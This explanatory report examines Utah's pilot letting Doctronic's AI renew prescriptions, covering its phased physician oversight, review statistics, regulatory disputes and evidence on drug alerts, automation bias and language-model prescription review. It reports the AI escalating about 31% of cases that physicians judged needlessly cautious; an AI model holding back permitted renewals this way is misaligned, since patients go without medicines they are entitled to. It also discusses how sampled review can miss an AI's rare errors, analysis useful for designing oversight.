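The trial's rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 despite being titled a draft. The office runs a programme that relaxes state rules for companies while they test AI products. The state's Division of Professional Licensing, which regulates health professionals, also signed the agreement.

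Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. She wants another 90 days' supply. Doctronic must first tell her that she is dealing with an AI, how it will use her data and how she can complain to the state. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), she then confirms that she is in Utah, names the drug, chooses a pharmacy, uploads her ID and a selfie, and pays $4.

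She also photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks the name against her ID. If it can't do this, she gets a message that it can't help and an email address for technical support. An email address is a poor fallback for someone who has three tablets left and has thrown away the bottle, but patients can also ask for a physician at any point.

Next, the system looks her up in Surescripts, a shared database of dispensing records. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said it covers about 95% of pharmacies. If her doctor has recently doubled the dose, the newer prescription should appear there, and the system has to escalate the case to a physician. This check is valuable because its evidence is independent of the patient, whose photograph may show an old bottle.

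The clinical questions depend much more on her own account. The system asks how she takes the drug, what it is for, whether it works and whether she has noticed side effects. It also has to ask about other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in her health and whether she has had the appropriate blood tests. Suppose she has started taking ibuprofen every day, which can harm the kidneys when taken with lisinopril. The interaction check should catch the problem if she mentions it. But she may leave it out because she bought it at a supermarket and doesn't think of it as a medicine, and the dispensing records probably won't show it either.

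If the patient's answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to the patient's pharmacy. In the first phase, a physician reviews the renewal before it is sent. The system must escalate cases that are too complex, contain conflicting information or suggest that the drug is causing harm. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

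The system may renew only the drugs listed in its formulary, and a request for any other drug fails regardless of the AI's confidence. The signed version of the formulary has 192 entries, from vitamin E to blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances such as opioids.

### The three phases

The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three steps.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | What the review can still prevent |
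|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | The patient getting the wrong drug |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Further doses, if the review is quick |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Mostly the same error in later patients |

Published accounts disagree about the first two phases. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement states twice that the number is 250 patients in total, and Healthesystems reads it the same way. The formulary has nine drug classes, so a per-class requirement would have required 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone in all of them.

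The difference matters most for the less common drugs. If 4% of the first 250 patients take a drug to prevent blood clots, physicians will have seen about ten such patients before phase two begins. Counting by class would have required 250 reviews of those drugs alone.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires a review of every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. A 10% sample would produce about 100 reviews, compared with at least 1,000 under the agreement. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the article may describe a later version.

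Phase one doesn't end automatically at 250 patients, because Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", as the state wrote in April 2026. The agreement lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score. The state and the company can therefore decide what counts as safe after they have seen the results. The agreement also sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two. The state says only that they will happen "soon after" the system issues a prescription.

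### Five months of results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a blood test. A second physician reviewed the disagreements. Agreement rose to 97% when counting cases where either physician found the renewal appropriate.

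At these percentages, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. The first physician would agree with 655 and question 65. The second physician would agree with the AI on about 43 of those 65, so at least one physician would support about 698 renewals. Neither would approve the remaining 22 or so without more information.

Because the second physician reviewed only the disagreements, the rate of agreement could rise but not fall. If the second physician had decided the 65 cases by tossing a coin, agreement would still have risen from 91% to about 95.5%. A fair second review would also include the 655 cases that the first physician approved. If the second physician had questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in 83% of all cases.

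The 91% is therefore the more useful figure, but it probably flatters the system too. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company has a financial reason to move on to the next phase. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each renewal, the review costs $7.50, which is more than the patient's $4 fee. Reviewing one renewal in ten would cost an average of 75 cents. (The hourly cost and the three minutes are invented.)

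TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* points out that the physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the woman on lisinopril never mentioned the ibuprofen, a physician who read her answers would probably approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement. The experiments on flawed advice suggest that physicians who can see the AI's recommendation may also be inclined to follow it. Still, these physicians questioned 9% of the recommendations, so they evidently weren't approving everything automatically.

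Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, so the precision of the 91% agreement rate is hard to judge. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommendations and agreed with 91, the true rate could plausibly be between about 84% and 95%.

Many of the questioned renewals may have been harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written after about three months, reports that Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But in phase one a physician can stop the AI's mistakes before they reach patients, so the lack of incidents is much better evidence about the AI and the physician together than about the AI alone.

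Reviewing physicians thought that 69% of the escalated cases needed a physician and that the system had been too cautious in the other 31%. For 1,000 requests, that is about 193 necessary escalations and 87 unnecessary ones. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If a looser setting approved 80 of the 87 unnecessary escalations but also 5 of the necessary ones, 80 patients would get their tablets sooner. Whether that was worth it would depend on what was wrong in the other five cases. The state seems to favour caution for now, and wrote in its data sheet that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

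### How many reviews it takes to find a rare error

Even a perfect record in phase one would leave a lot of room for error. If a share p of renewals contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in n reviews is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that makes serious errors in about 1.2% of renewals, or 120 in 10,000, would still have a 5% chance of getting through phase one's 250 reviews without any. With 5% as the cutoff, that is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record.

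The table's second column gives this upper limit for different numbers of reviews. The third gives the chance that the reviews would find no serious errors if the system made one per 1,000 renewals.

| Reviews without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of finding none at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 29% |
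| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The first row could describe the ten patients on blood thinners. Physicians could approve all ten renewals correctly and still know very little about how safely the system handles those drugs.

These limits assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean record in 250 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 2.4%. Some patients may also contribute several renewals, since Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says that many people come back for a second or third drug. Renewals for the same patient share a medical history and its omissions, so three of them are less informative than one renewal each for three patients.

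Sampling in phase three would find rare errors slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 has a serious error, a reviewer who sees 10% of renewals will find the first error after about 10,000 renewals on average, by which time the system will have made about ten. A 5% sample, which the agreement also permits, doubles both numbers. With a 10% sample, the reviewer would reach a 95% chance of finding at least one error only after about 30,000 renewals and 30 errors.

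Doctronic could find more errors with the same number of reviews by choosing which renewals to check. Suppose it processes 10,000 renewals with ten serious errors, eight of them among 800 renewals of higher-risk drugs. A random 10% sample uses 1,000 reviews and finds one error on average. If physicians instead review all 800 higher-risk renewals and a random 200 of the others, they find about eight. The company would still need the random reviews because its idea of which drugs are risky might be wrong.

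The system may also change during the trial, which would make the early reviews outdated. Doctronic plans to make regular updates and use clinical outcomes to further train the AI. TechTarget describes a commentary by Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, who warns that a vendor can significantly change an AI tool after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again.

The company has cited one larger study, which compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote the study. The patients had new complaints, so it didn't test whether the AI detects that a drug someone has taken for years is no longer safe.

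### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board advises the state on physician licensing, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill needs a clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

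The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. Its letter dates the agreement to 6 January 2026, but that was the day the state announced it, more than two months after the parties had signed.

The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They wrote that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They also said the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

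The reply is a good defence of phase one. As long as a physician reviews each case properly, patients face roughly the same risk as with any physician who renews a prescription remotely. The reply is a weaker defence of phases two and three, when the system will send renewals to pharmacies before a physician has seen them. The state promises to proceed only if the earlier phases are safe, but 250 patients are too few to show that serious errors are rare.

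The board's argument also has a weakness, because it compares the AI with a careful physician. In practice, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refill requests with little review. The state's AI office makes this point in a later memorandum but concedes that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals. If the usual review is cursory, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement, but nobody has compared the AI with doctors' usual review in this trial.

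Relations seem to have improved since then. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the board. The office has also begun an independent review of the trial. Doctronic's own second review left out the renewals that its physicians approved, so an independent reviewer could re-examine a random selection of them. According to the status page, an outside test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office considers harm to typical users unlikely.

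### What the dispensing record leaves out

In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's electronic health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts' dispensing records list the drugs pharmacies have supplied, but can miss other information that a health record may contain. This includes blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a pregnancy, or a note that a doctor has stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active.

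A man who takes metformin for diabetes might feel well, have no new side effects and collect his tablets every three months even though his kidneys have started to fail. When the system asks whether he has had his blood tests, he could truthfully answer yes without knowing that the last result was bad. That result, which would be a reason to reduce the dose or stop the drug, is in his doctor's file. The AI doesn't receive it, and neither does a physician who reviews only what the AI has collected.

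The memorandum compares three options. Option A would require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's health record or arrange a free video appointment before renewing any prescription. Option B would require it to recommend one of these steps on the patient's first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declined. Option C would change nothing.

The office recommended Option B, mainly because a strict requirement could exclude the people the trial is meant to help. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so they may have no up-to-date record to retrieve. The free appointment in Option A would help some of them, though others might decline it.

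The office also argued that the rest of the health system often works with incomplete information. In Utah, a pharmacist can already supply up to 30 days of some drugs, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. The office conceded in its memorandum that this comparison has limits, because the pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while an AI has only the patient's typed answers. It also acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, the focus of the trial.

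Its other main argument is that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a health record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This isn't convincing, because metformin is on the signed formulary, and the memorandum itself gives it as an example of a drug for which a kidney test is relevant. The formulary also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

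The case for accepting some of this risk rests on the harm patients suffer when they stop taking their drugs. The memorandum cites an estimate of about 125,000 US deaths a year from all failures to take medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, but he includes patients who can't afford the drug, and the $4 renewal fee doesn't cover the drug itself. According to the status page, the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases. The state may therefore have to decide whether to relax the physicians' review before it knows what patients gain.

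### Tighter rules for higher-risk drugs

The same memorandum proposes specific restrictions on drugs that members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had criticized.

| Drug | Main use | Proposed restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Preventing blood clots | Questions about bleeding, signs of stroke, new interacting drugs and surgery before each refill; first supply limited to 30 days; current blood tests on file; physician visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year |
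| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | Inflammation | No AI renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
| Chlorthalidone | High blood pressure | Blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

For anti-clotting drugs, a "yes" to any of the questions would send the case to a physician. A patient on apixaban who reports unusual bruising would be referred even if the AI classified the bruising as minor. The rule still depends on patients noticing their symptoms and reporting them honestly.

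Requiring blood tests on file goes further than Option B, because Doctronic would have to obtain the results before it could renew the drug. This requirement would have protected the man with failing kidneys if his drug had been apixaban, but the proposal doesn't extend it to metformin. The proposal also doesn't mention ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the signed formulary.

These are proposed changes to the agreement. Another would remove a clause in which Doctronic disclaims liability for malpractice. It is unclear how many have taken effect.

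### Who can authorize an AI to prescribe

Doctronic's system has no medical licence. A 2024 Utah law allows the state to waive specific requirements for a limited test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office can't do this without the agency that regulates the field. The licensing division agreed to let the AI authorize renewals and not to treat them as unlawful practice, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Either the office or Doctronic can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

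The division also promised not to act against a clinician who is only named as the prescriber on an AI renewal and has had no contact with the patient. In phases two and three, a prescription could therefore reach the pharmacy under a physician's name without any physician having looked at it. One reason to label AI renewals clearly is that someone who saw only the name could easily assume a physician had checked the prescription.

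A state can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. In January the FDA declined to comment on the trial and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

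That position could change. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later decide that such a system needs its authorization. Boyd has dealt with Utah's part of the law and left the federal part to the FDA.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Doctronic has permission from Utah, but under the bill the FDA would also have to examine the evidence. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has instead suggested a licensing system for AI, with common standards of readiness like those human clinicians have to meet.

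### The end of the first year and the trials that follow

The agreement's first term ended on 24 October 2026, 12 months after the last signature. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, but it is unclear whether the state granted one. Without an extension, the company would lose its protection from state enforcement. The trial was still in phase one in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the system in about ten months, or the state had continued the first phase beyond the minimum.

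Doctronic has also discussed its system with officials in Arizona, Texas and Missouri. Several states have programmes that suspend rules for new technology. But the law firm Hooper Lundy expects that agencies in Arizona, Delaware and Texas could have disputes like the one between Utah's AI office and its medical board, because those states have not settled who oversees clinical AI.

Utah is expanding its trials. In October 2026 it announced agreements that will let two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, test AI tools and report their findings. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme. Outside evaluation would address one of the main weaknesses in Doctronic's results, at least for the new trials.

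One of the new trials closely resembles Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an August AI system that will renew existing prescriptions for adults whose condition is stable. It also checks Surescripts and screens patients for suicidal thoughts, a sensible precaution when someone requests a 90-day supply of a drug that is dangerous in overdose. As in Doctronic's trial, prescribers will at first review renewals before they are issued, and in later phases will review them afterwards.

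Another company, Nolla Health, will let its AI prescribe certain acne treatments to patients who have never had them. The AI assesses a patient's skin from phone photographs of her face and may propose a treatment. According to Origo, the trial is limited to adults with mild or moderate acne and to drugs applied to the skin, and physicians will check the prescriptions at first. Creams for mild acne are generally less dangerous than blood thinners, but an AI writing a first prescription has no earlier prescription from a clinician to compare it with, as a renewal system does.

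## Drug alerts, pharmacist checks and other tests of a prescription

A prescription issued by an AI system still goes through later checks. In Utah, for example, a pharmacist still dispenses each renewal. These checks may catch errors that the system's approver misses. But each check covers only some possible errors, and people check less carefully when they believe somebody else has already checked.

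### From the order to the patient

When a doctor enters an order, the software shows an alert if it finds an unusual dose, a recorded allergy or an interaction with another drug on the patient's list. A pharmacist then reviews the order, and a person or a machine dispenses the drug. In hospital a nurse usually gives it to the patient, while at home the patient takes it alone.

| Check | What it relies on | What it often lacks | If an AI issues the order |
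|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering software | Dose ranges, recorded allergies, listed drugs | The reason for the drug; medicines bought without a prescription | Works only if the AI's orders go through it and some alerts can stop them |
| Pharmacist | The prescription and the pharmacy's records | Outside hospital, the diagnosis and blood tests | Remains |
| Dispensing | The approved order | Any sign that the order itself is wrong | Remains |
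| Nurse | The order and the patient's condition | The prescriber's reasons | Remains in hospital only |
| Patient | Earlier tablets and current symptoms | The correct dose | Remains |

Without a diagnosis, pharmacy software can miss a dangerous dose. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a 2007 test in which pharmacies entered unsafe orders to see whether their software would flag them. At 90% of pharmacies, the software detected that a patient was getting two similar blood thinners, but at only 27% did it detect a daily dose of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. Patients with arthritis take this drug once a week, and a daily dose can kill them. Some patients with other diseases do take it daily, so software can't tell whether a daily dose is an error unless it has the diagnosis. Today's systems may do better, but only if someone enters the diagnosis.

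An AI's developer also can't assume that later checks will catch many errors. Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues, in *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, followed children's chemotherapy at a Mexican hospital and found that staff intercepted only 3.7% of prescription errors. The study covered one hospital and one difficult treatment, so the interception rate may be much higher elsewhere.

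Some errors begin after the order, so a gate on the prescriber cannot stop them. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US health agency, describes an emergency nurse who misread a correct order for the epilepsy drug phenytoin and prepared ten times the dose. She took 32 vials from three dispensing machines, and the patient died within minutes of the infusion. In another AHRQ PSNet case, a pharmacy's label told a woman to take a hormone tablet twice a day instead of twice a week. She followed the label for five weeks, or about 70 tablets instead of 10, before her side effects led anyone to check it.

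### The overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 39 tablets of the antibiotic Septra at once. The correct dose was one tablet, according to UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). The boy had a rare genetic disease and was in hospital for a colonoscopy. He already took Septra at home, one tablet twice a day. Robert Wachter, who headed the hospital's division of hospital medicine, interviewed the staff involved and recounts what happened in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

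The error began when a pharmacist asked the doctor to re-enter the order as 160 mg, or one tablet, according to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. The ordering screen still used the unit from the earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so when the doctor typed 160, the software multiplied it by the boy's weight. The resulting order was for 38½ tablets, which implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg.

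This mistake multiplies the dose by the patient's weight in kilograms, so a 70 kg adult would get 70 times the intended dose and a 4 kg baby would get four times. The baby's overdose would be much harder to notice, because four times a small dose still looks like a plausible amount.

The doctor dismissed the alert that appeared. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* reports that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". They had some reason to, since ordering Tylenol every four hours for a child with a fever was enough to trigger one, according to *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book *The Digital Doctor*. She had also just typed the number the pharmacist had asked for. Like the Citigroup trader, who saw the expected 58 million in the wrong field, she could see the right figure on the screen.

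A pharmacist at the hospital had to approve every order before it went from the doctor to the nurse, as another chapter, *The Pharmacist*, explains. The pharmacist got an alert too and dismissed it. He shared a room the size of a motor home with three other pharmacists, and alerts about other drugs kept appearing. He was also expecting a corrected order for 160 mg and probably thought this was it. Wachter's interviewer, who had read the book, recalled that the pharmacist knew the doctor, thought highly of her and guessed that the dose was part of a new protocol.

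The order then went to a $7 million dispensing robot, which packed the tablets. Wachter thinks a technician pouring them from a jar would have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist about the order. Nobody had designed the technician's job as a check on the dose, so the hospital may not have realized it was losing a check when it bought the robot.

The nurse found the order strange, but she was working on an unfamiliar floor and didn't want to look foolish. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) adds that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and when she scanned the first tablet, the barcode scanner confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. But the scanner only checked whether the drug and the number of tablets matched the order, so it would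 have flagged an error if she had given just one tablet.

Her reasoning would have been sound if the earlier checks had worked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital's orders include 100 accidental overdoses and 10 very high doses that a doctor intended. Without any earlier checks, a nurse who sees a startling dose should assume a mistake, because mistakes outnumber intended doses by ten to one. If the doctor's software and the pharmacist remove 99 of the 100 mistakes, a startling dose is ten times more likely to be intended than mistaken. If they remove only half, mistakes still outnumber intended doses by five to one. The nurse can't tell from the order which situation she is in. The screen showed her that two people had approved it, but apparently not that both had dismissed an overdose alert.

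The boy was the last person who could have caught the error before he took the tablets. He knew what he took at home, but when the nurse asked him about the dose, he said he didn't know, and he swallowed them. The staff discovered the error only when he became anxious and slightly confused and felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a major seizure and spent about an extra week in intensive care, but he survived.

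According to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), the hospital, in its own analysis, blamed complicated ordering software, alert fatigue, an overloaded pharmacy, a nurse away from her usual floor and a culture that may have discouraged questions. The hospital fired nobody and let Wachter publish the case. He still believes computers have made prescribing safer overall, which seems right, since they prevent errors once caused by illegible handwriting.

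An AI that issued the order could weaken the later checks in the same way. A pharmacist who knows that the AI escalates doubtful cases may assume the rest are safe, including one where the AI misread a unit.

### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors override most drug alerts in most of the hospitals studied. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, cites work by Phansalkar and colleagues in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts, or 92%, in 2020.

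A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons for overrides were that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did so, about 60% of the overrides followed the alert's advice. But a doctor in a hurry can pick the first acceptable reason from a list. The study counted the reasons doctors gave and did not track what happened to the patients afterwards.

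AHRQ PSNet describes a study of one US hospital where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. It was 98% for alerts about duplicate drugs and 96.5% for alerts about allergies. For alerts that suggested a different drug, it was 26.4% when the reason was the patient's age and 2.2% when it was the patient's kidneys. The hospital used an old ordering system that it had built itself, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial software.

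Doctors are often right to override an allergy alert because the patient's record is wrong. A patient may have had an upset stomach from penicillin as a child and taken it safely ever since, but the software still lists an allergy. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that such false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also dismiss the alerts that matter. This may have happened with the kidney alerts, although the doctors could also have thought those alerts were wrong.

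The software itself can be largely at fault, as it was at one academic hospital in the same review. Doctors there received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later analysis found that 92% had no clinical importance, which left about four useful alerts. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden 92% of them, so an override rate that high doesn't show whether the doctors were judging alerts well. The hospital withdrew the system and replaced it with a more selective one that produced 75% fewer alerts, or about 12 per admission. If the new system kept all four useful alerts, a third of its alerts would be useful, compared with one in twelve before.

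Override rates aren't high everywhere. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, another Saudi study, examined 46,212 alerts and found that doctors overrode only 22% in the emergency department and 29% in outpatient clinics. The most frequent alerts were for maximum single doses and major interactions, which may partly explain the lower rates.

Doctors also respond differently to alerts about a new drug than to alerts about one the patient has taken before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain common painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. When the patient had taken such a painkiller before, they accepted only 40%. The remaining figures imply that they accepted 912 of the 949 alerts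 for patients who had not, or 96%.

Past tolerance of a drug is relevant to renewals because everyone who asks for one has taken the drug before. It is evidence that the drug suits the patient, but that evidence weakens as the patient ages or their kidneys decline. If a company trained a renewal agent on doctors' past overrides, the agent could learn to ignore warnings about drugs the patient has tolerated before.

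### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Software can lead a prescriber into an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong suggestion, for example by prescribing a harmful drug. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the software doesn't flag a problem and so nobody orders a needed kidney test or questions the dose.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an error of commission involving two drugs with similar names. A patient needed Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but a member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the ordering system. The nurse noticed that the dispensing cabinet's display didn't match the handwritten entry in the patient's medication record but, like the nurse in San Francisco, she trusted the machine.

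In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had medical students prescribe for invented patients with correct alerts, wrong alerts or no alerts. The students missed fewer prescribing errors when the alerts were correct. When the software failed to warn them, they missed more errors than they did without any software, and many acted on false alarms. Experienced doctors might do better than students, but they also see far more alerts and may be more used to relying on them.

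Software that makes people less careful can still be worth having. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors working alone miss 400 of 1,000 dangerous orders. With software that detects 900 of them, the doctors heed most of the warnings and miss only 180 of those 900. They are less careful with the other 100 and miss 60 of them instead of 40. In total they miss 240 instead of 400. Patients as a group are much safer, but those whose problem isn't in the software's data are worse off. For an AI that renews prescriptions, those patients would include people whose blood test results it can't access.

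Some evidence suggests that wrong advice leads clinicians to give unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients got unnecessary heart drugs or blood thinners in 10% of cases.

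### Language models that check prescriptions

The most detailed results on whether a language model can help pharmacists find errors come from *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which used a random sample of 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. For each prescription, one of two junior pharmacists worked alone and the other saw a language model's comments. Senior pharmacists independently decided which prescriptions were inappropriate.

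| | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught (of 62) | 34 (55%) | 61 (98%) | 62 (100%) |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged (of 151) | 9 (6%) | 5 (3%) | 15 (10%) |
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | 1.12 minutes | Not comparable |

The combination of pharmacist and AI was clearly better than a junior pharmacist working alone, and it took half the time. The pharmacists judged the AI's comments for themselves. The AI wrongly flagged 15 prescriptions and the pharmacists using it wrongly flagged only five, so they must have rejected at least ten of its false alarms. They also rejected one correct warning, which is why the combination caught 61 errors and the AI alone caught 62.

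But the study could hardly test the more dangerous kind of over-reliance, in which pharmacists overlook an error because the model missed it. The model caught all 62 inappropriate prescriptions. With only 62 cases, its true catch rate could be as low as 94%, which would mean missing six of every 100 errors. At the 55% rate in the study, a pharmacist who still read every prescription independently might find three of those six, while one who read only the AI's comments would find none. The halved review time could mean that the pharmacists worked more efficiently or that they read less, and the averages don't show which.

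Reliance may also grow over months, which a test of 213 prescriptions can't detect. In *Dear Abby PharmD, Should I second-guess AI's Every Move?* (Atherton, 2026), a pharmacist writes to an advice column that the pharmacy's new AI has been right so often that they now click through its alerts without reading the full explanation. One letter doesn't show how common this is, but the behavior is what one would expect from the experiments on automation bias.

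The study doesn't show whether the model can detect serious interactions or confirmed contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe), because none of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions in the sample had either. In 51 of them, the drug didn't suit the recorded diagnosis, though in some of these the doctor may have left a diagnosis out. Eleven had a wrong dose and five duplicated another drug.

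Liu and colleagues gave the model the official package insert for each drug, found by its exact code. This cut the share of prescriptions for which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. If the system had no insert for a drug, it would flag the prescription for manual review, which is safer than letting the model answer from memory.

Other studies support the same conclusion but are further from practice. Ong and colleagues found in 2025 that a model and a clinician together detected more medication errors than either did alone, according to Liu and colleagues. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, compared five models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese skills competition for pharmacists. A competition question has an official answer and includes the facts needed to reach it. The case of the man in Utah whose kidneys have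 started to fail is harder because his latest blood test is missing.

None of these studies measured whether patients came to less harm. Liu and colleagues used prescriptions that the hospital had already issued, so their results did not affect anyone's care. The benefit of catching 27 more inappropriate prescriptions depends on what was wrong with them. If most lacked only a diagnosis, correcting them would improve the hospital's records more than patients' safety. A trial that counted hospital admissions or dangerous blood test results would settle this, but it would need many more prescriptions because serious harm is rare.

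### Limits, test results and alerts that would help

A hard limit on the dose would have stopped the San Francisco order whatever the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse believed. HealthTrust's *MAR-Loperamide Max Dose Warning* (2025) describes one in use for loperamide, a diarrhoea drug. Once an adult has had 16 mg within 24 hours, the hospital's software blocks staff from recording another dose, and they have to contact the prescriber. The maximum is lower for children, and the software treats the drug as unsuitable for those under two. Because the limit applies to the 24-hour total, it also stops individually normal doses from adding up to too much.

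Hard limits can't replace every warning, because some patients need unusual doses. AHRQ PSNet reports that nearly 90% of overrides of maximum-dose alerts in intensive care were appropriate, and that the most common drug was insulin. A hard block at the usual maximum would have delayed treatment for many of those patients. It makes more sense to set the hard block well above any dose a doctor might intend and a soft one at the usual maximum. For Septra, a hard block at ten tablets would have caught the boy's 38½ but not the baby's fourfold dose, so the limit should also depend on age or weight.

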